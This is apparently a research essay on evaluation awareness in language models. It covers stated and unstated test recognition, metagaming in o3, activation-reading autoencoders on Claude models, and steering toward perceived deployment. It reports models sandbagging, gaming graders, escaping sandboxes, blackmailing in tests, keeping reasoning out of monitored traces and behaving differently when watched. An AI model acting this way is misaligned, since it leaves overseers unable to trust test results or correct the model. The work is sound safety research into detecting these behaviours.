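Signal detection theory, the statistics of yes-or-no judgements, offers a rough way to reconcile the figures. Suppose each transcript gives the model an impression of how test-like it is. These impressions follow a bell curve for real conversations and another of the same width for tests, with averages d standard deviations apart. The model answers "evaluation" when the impression exceeds a cut-off c, measured from the average for real conversations. Then

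pairwise accuracy = Φ(d / √2)

share of tests recognised = Φ(d − c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The pairwise scores give d = 0.82 for Opus 4.5 and d = 1.19 for Opus 4.6. To recognise 12.5% of tests, Opus 4.5 must have had a cut-off of 1.97. For Opus 4.6 and its 45.5%, the cut-off comes to 1.30. With its predecessor's cut-off, Opus 4.6 would have recognised only about 22%.

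On these assumptions, better detection accounts for less than half of the rise, and a greater readiness to say "evaluation" accounts for the rest. False alarms on real conversations would have risen from about 2% to about 10%. The calculation assumes that both kinds of question draw on the same transcripts and the same impression, which may be wrong. But it shows that a model can report nearly four times as many tests after becoming only moderately better at spotting them.

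The 43-point difference between 2.3% and 45.5% also doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 silently recognised a test. The institute did not specify which tasks the questioned transcripts came from. If they were ordinary coding tasks, and the spontaneous remarks came from the sabotage scenarios, the two rates describe different material. Even if both rates came from identical transcripts, the model may have formed some of its judgements only when asked.

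### Why a stated rate can fall

Let ρ be the share of runs in which a model recognises a test, and w the share of those runs in which it writes this down. Ignoring mistaken remarks, the stated rate is

s = ρ · w

Opus 4.5's 11.0% could mean that it recognised 22% of its tests and mentioned half of them. Opus 4.6's 2.3% could then come from recognising 4.6% and still mentioning half, or from recognising 46% and mentioning one in twenty. The stated rate is the same either way, and the two cases have opposite implications for a safety test. (The effect on estimates of misbehaviour is a separate problem.)

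w could also fall for an innocent reason, such as a model refusing less often. Opus 4.5 refused 60% of the institute's safety research tasks, while Opus 4.6 refused 26% and gave justifications that suggested less suspicion of the user. A model that refuses has to give a reason, and one it might give is that the task looks like a test. If every remark about being tested had come with a refusal, and only the refusal rate had changed, the stated rate would have dropped from 11.0% to about 4.8%, which would explain most of the fall but not all.

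The rate for Opus 4.6 isn't always low either. Apollo Research saw high levels of stated recognition when it tested two early checkpoints of the model in January 2026. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

The best evidence on how stated rates change during training comes from a broader category of remarks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside a scenario's own story "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model that reasons this way can be wrong about who is watching or what they reward.

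The post, on OpenAI's alignment blog, examines OpenAI's o3 over a period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. This training targeted only capabilities and came before any safety training. The rate of explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests, while metagaming rose on both. In one test, metagaming increased even though the reasoning traces stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not cause the increase there.

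The changes between that stage and the released model varied from test to test. In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a quiz where a high score would count against the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

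The log task result may be a success for safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that o3 may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of the trace, and they could not yet tell which. Misbehaviour nearly disappeared, but the same would happen if the model silently recognised the test and behaved accordingly.

Their quiz experiment suggests that a model may also fail to mention a test because being tested has no bearing on its next step. The prompt told o3 outright that it was in an evaluation. In the standard version, scoring above a threshold would block deployment, while in the control version, scoring below it would. Over the course of training, o3 talked significantly more about the evaluation only in the standard version, where it had a reason to underperform.

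Changes in a model's vocabulary can also distort measurements of stated recognition. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be overseeing or grading it, and finding these terms took extensive manual reading. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the research organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A judge with a rubric written for plainer language could report a fall in stated recognition when only the wording had changed.

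### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning, so more of it may go unstated. When OpenAI prevented GPT-6 Astra from producing a reasoning trace, the model could still do far more than its predecessors could under the same restriction. The UK institute's tests suggested that the length of the tasks it can complete without a trace may have grown about tenfold. Noticing that an inbox looks staged takes less reasoning than many of the tasks Astra can already do this way.

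Astra's traces are also shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly so. Astra also controls what its traces contain better than earlier models did in traces of the same length. When OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it depends on inside unrelated text, and most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade. Since Astra can often keep a word out of its trace on request, it could presumably keep out "test" as well, but that doesn't mean it does so unasked.

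### Recent rates

The rate at which models say they are being evaluated has not fallen in every model since Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports significantly higher rates for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. It describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as significant, and adds that the model doesn't always put either into words.

OpenAI's models show a rise too. In a simulation built from internal coding tasks, OpenAI found stated recognition in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. In Apollo's tests, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate was higher still at its highest setting, which could reflect more suspicion or just more reasoning in which to express it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted on the blog thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation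 awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blog infers that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course, but an increase between two models is weak evidence for that.

These increases are somewhat easier to interpret than the fall in Opus 4.6. Astra's shorter traces should, if anything, have lowered its stated rate on the coding tasks, but that rate was more than three times Sol's. Either Astra recognised the simulation more often, or it was more likely to write about the possibility when it did.

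## Anthropic's readings of Claude's activations

Anthropic can read its own models' activations, so it doesn't have to rely on what Claude writes. A probe reduces an activation to a score for one property that researchers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that instead turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found signs that the models recognized they were being tested in tests where they had written nothing about it.

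### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and computes an activation from it. For an activation h and a description z, the error is

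E = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output and every h has length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves AR(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to small errors.

The researchers tracked progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average error divided by the average squared distance between h and the mean activation. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

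Without initial training, the copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Opus's guesses therefore influenced how the verbaliser writes, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

This training rewards a description for how accurately the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, even if the description is false. As an invented example, suppose the activation for a passage about Korean royal history is (0.6, 0.8). The description "a historical text" is true but vague, and the reconstructor turns it into (0.2, 0.6), for an error of 0.20. Another description names a Korean king who doesn't appear in the passage. Passages about different Korean kings produce similar activations, so the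 reconstructor turns this description into (0.5, 0.8), and the false description gets the higher reward because its error is only 0.01.

In practice, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training didn't lower that rate. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated ones.

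These results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check, but a claim about the model's belief could be wrong in the same way. Much of what people write about AI systems and blackmail concerns safety tests, so the words "safety test" might help to rebuild the activation even if the model has no view about its own situation. A good reconstruction can also omit the belief. At a score of 0.7, the description leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which could include the model's recognition of a test.

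The verbaliser might also recognise the test. It began as a copy of Opus 4.6, which picked out the evaluation from a pair of transcripts 80% of the time in the UK institute's comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is a smaller problem for the verbaliser than for a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives only one activation and can't combine clues from the whole transcript.

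### Checks on the descriptions

The researchers checked whether the two models were passing information through word order or phrasing in a way that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations.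 Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. This is some of the best evidence for the method, but the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In a third experiment, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, so the researchers knew the right answer in advance. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the work, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in under 3% without one. It had no access to the training data behind the motive in either case. Descriptions of activations from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned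 only some of the habits the motive produced. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder reads a layer two-thirds of the way through, so it could miss the model's recognition that it is being evaluated if that is easier to read at another layer.

Nobody knows what Opus 4.6 believed in any particular test, so the researchers varied conditions that should affect its belief. The descriptions indicated recognition more often for tests than for real use. The researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and the recognition rate fell or stayed the same in every one, although several differences were small enough to be noise. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the rate in all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

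These results could also occur if the readings don't track the model's belief that it is being evaluated. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. This made the question more believable but also removed the exam format, and Devbunova's work on probes shows that a measure can easily respond to format alone. The steering result is partly circular, because a tool that reads activations should detect a direction that researchers have added to them, whatever its effect on the model's belief.

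### Rates in tests and real use

Anthropic reports signs that Opus 4.6 recognized it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source software. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though the model never stated in that test that it was being evaluated. The rate was below 1% on real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

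To calculate such a rate, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. A judge model then read the descriptions, and one description that indicated recognition of the evaluation was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

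The number of tokens has a large effect on the result. Suppose each token independently has a 0.6% chance of producing a flag. Then

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

of transcripts get one. With 10 tokens the rate would be about 6%, and with 500 it would be about 95%, although nothing about the model had changed. Real flags probably cluster, so the effect would be smaller in practice, but the researchers themselves call their rule arbitrary. Reading every token of a long transcript would be impractical, since the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

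Real use provides a rough check on false positives, because every flag is a mistake if the work is real and the model takes it as real. Besides the claude.ai conversations, the researchers used 50 of Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions. The judge flagged two of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Taking 4% as the approximate level of noise, the researchers counted 10 of 16 tests with rates above 5%. In seven of those ten, the model never said it recognized the test.

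This check assumes that users aren't testing the model themselves, but some surely are. People try out new models with puzzles, trick questions and attempts to get around the safeguards. If the model recognises such a test, the flag is correct, and the real-use rate overstates the tool's errors. The same is true when the model mistakes real work for a test. People who agree to share their data may also use Claude differently from people who don't.

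A more serious difficulty is that false positives may depend on the material. The judge counted a description as showing recognition if it included phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" or "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of hard science questions). Those phrases show that the model's activations resemble ones produced by benchmark material, but the model may not believe that someone is testing it now. If a developer pasted a bug report used in SWE-bench into Claude Code, the activations might well get the same description. Ordinary claude.ai conversations seldom contain such material, so a low rate there doesn't rule out false positives on benchmarks. To partly address this, the researchers included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, which look more like safety tests. They report that recognition was low in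 their real-use samples generally.

The tool can also miss recognition that the model states outright. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed recognition less often than the model's own words did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily skip the sentence where the model mentioned a test. But even tokens right next to such a sentence produced descriptions that showed no recognition.

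### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used a verbaliser on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. The transcripts came from the main automated audit, after a judge model had removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. This time the verbaliser read the activation just before each of Claude's replies, where Claude often stores information about what it is going to write. Anthropic counted the results by turn rather than by transcript.

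| Sign of recognition in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal reading only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The system card's text gives the first two figures and a combined 7.6% for the rest. The three-way split of that 7.6% comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the card that reproduces the numbers in the card's chart.

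Anthropic's headline figure is much higher. In its summary, the company says that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic appears to have counted "conversation branches" for this figure, since the detailed results show no unstated recognition in 71.3% of branches, which leaves 28.7%. A full audit transcript can contain several branches. Anthropic adds that a majority of full transcripts contain some internal recognition, perhaps partly because some audits end with a conversation that openly discusses evaluation.

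The figures for turns and branches are compatible. If every turn had an independent 6.5% chance of a flag, a branch of five turns would have a 28.5% chance of at least one. The 29% for Mythos Preview and the 26% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified are not comparable, because the tests, the tokens and the unit of counting all differ.

In one audit scenario, Mythos Preview played the assistant of a fictional credit union. A customer asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and hinted that they might be thinking of suicide. The model gently offered crisis-line resources, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a person who might be in distress. But the verbaliser's text described an AI safety test and an assistant being marked against a rubric. The model may have recognised the test without saying so. Alternatively, its activations may have captured how closely the conversation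 resembled published examples of good crisis support, which often come from tests.

Flags were again rare in real use. In 465 of Anthropic's Claude Code transcripts, the verbaliser's text indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. The model never stated this itself. False positives at that rate would account for only a small part of the 6.8% of audit turns with an internal flag. Anthropic cautions that the rate might be higher in real situations with higher stakes, where it matters most for these audits.

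### How much the internal reading misses

The table allows a rough estimate of sensitivity, the share of true recognition that a measure detects. The model stated recognition in 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1% of turns, and the verbaliser's text agreed in 0.3%. The internal reading therefore flagged

0.3 / 1.1 ≈ 27%

of the turns in which the model itself mentioned a test. Because the published shares are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 32%. For comparison, the reading flagged about 6.6% of the turns with no such remark. The two measures are clearly related, but the internal one missed nearly three-quarters of the cases that anyone could find by reading the transcript.

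Timing might explain some of the missed turns. The verbaliser reads the activation before the reply starts, but the model may only begin to suspect a test partway through its reasoning. Other missed turns may mention a possible test in passing, with no belief behind it. If so, the 27% would understate how well the verbaliser detects a settled belief.

It could also overstate the tool's sensitivity to unstated recognition. A model that writes about a test presumably represents the idea strongly, at least while it is writing, and fainter or less conscious-seeming recognition could be harder to find. The missing recognition next to explicit remarks in the blackmail test suggests that timing is not the whole explanation. (Researchers can use the overlap between two measures to estimate how much both have missed, but only with assumptions about how their errors are related.)

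Anthropic tried a second internal measure, a probe built from pairs of prompts, one with and one without a statement that the situation was a test. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's results. Anthropic was more confident in individual transcripts that both methods clearly flagged, but the weak agreement overall means that at least one method measures recognition poorly.

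### Anthropic's inference and its later caveats

Anthropic considered the 29% low enough to support its safety assessment. It wrote that this, together with many other sources of evidence, gave it "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in extreme cases. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, the implied reasoning is that behaviour in the remaining 71% is a more reliable guide.

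That is reasonable if the model took the situation for real in most of the remaining 71%, but the measurements don't establish this. The absence of a flag may mean that the model believed it was deployed, that it never considered the matter, or that it recognised the evaluation and the verbaliser missed this. If the model also recognised the evaluation in all of the 9.4% of turns with unclear signs, the share of turns with recognition would rise from 7.6% to 17.0%.

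Rates of unstated recognition also varied, and were particularly high in scenarios that threatened the model with shutdown, gave it a great deal of autonomy in high-stakes work or let it discover something unethical during a routine task. These are some of the situations in which a developer most needs to know what the model would do. The unflagged cases probably include fewer of them, and could look reassuring partly for that reason. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores between these scenarios and the others, which is mildly reassuring. But the scenarios also differ in how they tempt the model, so similar scores don't show that recognition had no effect.

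Anthropic has since been more explicit about the limits of such measurements. In its 2026 Risk Report, the company acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). It plans to keep making its tests more realistic, for instance by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts. It also plans to maintain arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on evidence from monitoring deployed models.

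According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The change was therefore not simply a response to models recognising evaluations without saying so.

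Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic wants better internal measures partly because its models can now do more reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and using tools that inspect activations has become more urgent.

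### Newer Claude models

The cards for later models describe related signs, though often of a slightly different belief. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the Claude Fable 5 card, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high. Nearly all of this awareness was unstated, and in 6% of those episodes the model was actively trying to exploit the grader.

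That 24% isn't comparable to the 29% for Mythos Preview. Training tasks often do have graders, so a model that thinks about one during training may be right about its situation, without believing that it is in a safety test. The episodes also don't show how often the model would think about graders during real work. They do show that unstated reasoning of this general kind also occurs outside Anthropic's audits.

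The clearest evidence for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, comes from what they wrote. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

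Over the same period, results on one important safety test improved sharply. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine a program) and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall could be due to better training, or to the models recognising such tests more often and behaving accordingly.

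## Steering a model to act as if it were deployed

The sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2 would be easier to interpret if Anthropic could run the same scenarios on a copy of the model that took them for real. Probes, judges and questions can only search for runs in which that happened, and for some tasks there may be none. Steering is an attempt to produce such runs. Researchers take a direction that separates "test" from "deployment" and add a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model works. To push an activation h towards deployment, they compute

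h′ = h − α · v̂

where v̂ points from deployment to test and α sets the strength. In the earlier two-activation example, v̂ was (0.8, 0.6) and one test case had activations (5, 2) and a score of 5.2. Steering with α = 2 changes the activations to (3.4, 0.8) and the score to 3.2, which is below the threshold of 4.1. The score falls by exactly α whatever happens to the model's belief, so the same probe can't show whether the steering worked. Researchers have to look at behaviour, and they need a model whose behaviour under each belief they already know.

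### A model that writes type hints in tests

Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda (2025) built a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a property researchers want to study, for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They started with Llama Nemotron 49B, a reasoning model. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua describe what the training taught it in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*. The model writes Python type hints (optional notes that state what kind of value a variable holds) when it is being evaluated, but not when it is deployed. It treats any interaction with Wood Labs, a fictional evaluation company, as an evaluation. It also uses emojis with real users and avoids them with evaluators.

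The first stage of training used synthetic documents describing a world in which all this was true. After that stage alone, the model often ignored the Wood Labs cue if the user's message suggested deployment. A second stage taught it to keep behaving as if it were being evaluated even when the user's message suggested otherwise. Anton de la Fuente, commenting on the work, explains that a highly capable model presumably wouldn't be fooled by a user who simply tells it that it is deployed.

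Type hints are convenient to study because they are harmless, so safety training gives a model no particular reason to write or omit them. In a blackmail test, by contrast, steering might alter the result by weakening the model's refusals without changing its beliefs about the situation.

Hua and colleagues computed the steering direction from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast evaluation with deployment, averaging as for a contrastive probe. They extracted it from the original Nemotron, before either stage of training. That model had not yet learned to link evaluations with type hints, so the direction can't have picked up the link from the training. Evaluators would be in a similar position with a commercial model, since they don't know in advance what it does differently in tests.

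Steering with this direction made the trained model act as if it were deployed even when the Wood Labs cue was present. Kroiz and colleagues then repeated the steering on the first-stage model, with and without a reasoning trace. The use of type hints moved in the direction of the steering in both conditions, so the effect doesn't depend on the model writing about its situation first. (They had to discard about 17% of the responses meant to be free of reasoning, because the model reasoned anyway.)

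This is good evidence that a direction built from plain statements about evaluation can reverse a behaviour that depends on recognising an evaluation. It's weaker evidence about models that learned to behave well in tests by themselves, because the model here learned the behaviour from documents about "evaluation" and "deployment", the same two ideas that the 16 pairs contrast. A commercial model's caution might depend on a vaguer sense that a scenario is too neat, which these pairs could miss.

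### Steering compared with telling the model

The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model that it isn't being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares the two approaches on a different model, a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to put a special mark in its answer when it recognises a test. The researchers rebuilt Hua and colleagues' direction in the original Qwen model and applied it at six layers. The table shows how often the mark appeared.

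| Prompts | No intervention | Told it is deployed | Told it is not being evaluated | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Steering worked better than stating that the model was deployed, but much worse than stating that it was not being evaluated. The researchers point out that deployment and evaluation can overlap, so a model can believe both that it is deployed and that it is being tested. This overlap may also weaken any direction built from "evaluation" and "deployment" prompts.

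Prompting also does better in general comparisons. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests a range of steering methods on two models, and none beat prompting once side effects count against the result. But a prompt works only if the model believes it. The Qwen model had not been trained to distrust such statements, whereas Hua and colleagues trained their model to distrust them and steering still worked. So prompting may not keep its advantage on a suspicious model, which is the kind that evaluators most need to test.

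### When a steered run counts as perceived deployment

A steered run shows how a model acts when it believes it is deployed only if the steering changes the model's belief and affects behaviour through that belief alone. The steering must also be weak enough to leave the model's abilities intact. Otherwise, the model may fail at blackmail only because it can no longer write a coherent email.

Suppose a model would misbehave in a share r₀ of a suite's runs if it took them all for real, and in a share r₁ if it recognised them all as tests. If steering produces perceived deployment in a share k of the runs, whichever tasks they contain, the measured rate is

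m_steered = k · r₀ + (1 − k) · r₁ + e

where e is whatever the steering does to behaviour by other routes. Take a model with r₀ = 20% and r₁ = 0. If steering changes its belief in half the runs and does nothing else, the measured rate is 10%. A model that would never misbehave under either belief also reaches 10% if the steering damages its refusals enough to make e = 10%. The results look the same, although only the first model has a problem that the ordinary test concealed.

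One way to estimate e is to steer the model towards deployment on tasks that it already takes for real. Its belief has nowhere to move, so any change in behaviour must come from something else. (The side effects could still be different on more dangerous tasks.)

The usual control is to steer with an unrelated direction of similar size and see whether behaviour changes as much. Results so far are mixed. Nayan and colleagues' random direction had almost no effect on their Llama model's ability to identify tests. But unrelated directions did change behaviour when the UK AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's steering method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in the blackmail test. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the institute built control directions from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with evaluation, such as a woman putting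 a book on the top shelf or the bottom shelf. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to frequent remarks about being tested and no blackmail. The shelf direction's effect was about as large as that of the direction from Hua and colleagues' prompts.

The bookshelf direction affected GLM-5's remarks about testing as well as its blackmail, so it may have changed the model's belief by accident. It may also have disturbed several things at once. A researcher therefore can't assume that a direction works by changing the model's belief about being tested just because it was derived from sentences about tests. The institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably show that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

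Controls can also fail by resembling the target direction too closely. Suppose a researcher makes a control from the same 16 pairs by randomly swapping which prompt counts as the "test". The average of the 16 random signs is typically about 1/√16 = 0.25 away from zero, so about a quarter of whatever the pairs have in common remains in the control. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines this leakage and argues that auditors need suitable controls and calibration before they attribute a change to a labelled direction.

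*Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that stronger steering generally increases both the intended effect and the side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict from unsteered outputs which other behaviours a direction will alter. Such predictions would help testers reject a bad direction before they use it. In a forum experiment, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, larger models had a narrower range of strengths that changed the answer without harming the model. That experiment steered models to contradict well-known facts, and its author suspects that a vague inference such as "this may be a test" is easier to shift safely.

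### Anthropic's steering of Claude

In posts on the Alignment Forum, Hua compares the results of steering two Claude models, which Anthropic did during safety testing. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of tests made it say less often that it was being tested, and sometimes made it misbehave more. Steering Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used some of the prompts from Hua's paper, also made the model say this less often but hardly changed how much it misbehaved.

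Hua tentatively suggests that different training had made Opus 4.5 rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. That would be good news, but it is also possible that the steering had too little effect. Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 only at its middle layer, and the model still sometimes said it was being tested. When Nayan and colleagues steered three open models at a single layer, the models' AUROC for telling tests from real use changed by at most 0.017. Hua would steer at several layers and try to eliminate such statements.

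A reader who replied to Hua doubted that this would help. The reader argued that steering could stop the model from mentioning a test by making it less willing to say controversial things, or less aware of what influenced its decisions, while its recognition of the test still affected its behaviour. Hua answered that the effects on stated and unstated recognition are probably well correlated if the direction comes from contrasting prompts, and less correlated if it comes from examples of the model stating its recognition.

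### Directions taken from reasoning traces

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) started from examples of models stating that they recognised a test. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, one naming a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously fictitious one, such as an address containing ".mock", and gave them to three open reasoning models. A judge model marked passages in which the model expressed suspicion of a test and passages in which it only worked on the task. The researchers averaged the activations over each passage and trained a probe to separate the two kinds. At the best layer, the probe classified 92.7% to 95.4% of held-out passages correctly.

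These labels come from the model's own reasoning rather than from a description of the situation in the prompt, so they are closer to what the model registered in each case. However, a direction learned from passages about testing may represent writing about tests, and it may also represent refusal. In several published examples, the model writes both that it may be in a test and that it will refuse. Qwen3-32B carried out 14.5% of the requests that led to its "aware" passages and 46.1% of those that led to the others.

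Abdelnabi and Salem steered a model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the 800 rows of its weights most closely aligned with that direction. On 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, steering away from awareness stopped all three models from saying that they were being tested. It did not significantly change how often the judge considered the harmful task done, though the judge may have missed partial compliance.

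The researchers therefore built a stricter test of 150 paired requests, such as requests to forge a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". They counted a model as complying if it made a non-empty call to a document-writing tool.

| Model | Institution named | Unmodified | Steered away from awareness | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
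| QwQ-32B | Fictitious | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Fictitious | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Fictitious | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more when steered towards awareness and less when steered away from it. This would make sense if these models give less weight to harm when they think nothing is real, in which case a test they recognised would exaggerate the danger. Qwen3, by contrast, complied about twice as often when steered away from awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that a hidden suspicion of being tested had made Qwen3 comply less. The published version of the study, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also reports that the size and direction of the effects vary between models.

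The conclusion about Qwen3 may be right, but damage to the model's tendency to refuse could produce the same numbers. Removing a direction that partly represents "suspect a test and refuse" might make a model more compliant whatever it believes. This explanation fails for QwQ. Its "aware" passages were also associated with refusal, but steering it away from awareness made it less compliant. Edits of the same size in unrelated directions would help to show whether damaged refusals explain the Qwen3 result. The steering strengths also differed, with α up to 0.07 towards awareness and up to 0.35 away from it, so the two steered columns do not show equal and opposite edits.

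### Context and behaviour directions

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, addresses this confusion between belief and action. Using a model trained to behave differently in tests, it splits the single direction between evaluation and deployment into context directions, which relate to recognising the situation, and behaviour directions, which relate to choosing what to do.

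The distinction between context and behaviour directions matters because only a context direction can make a model believe it is deployed. Steering the type-hint model along a behaviour direction could remove its type hints while it still believed it was being tested, much as an instruction to omit them would. The result would look like a change of belief. The equivalent mistake in a blackmail test would be to steer a model towards harmful action and then report that it had been hiding a harmful disposition.

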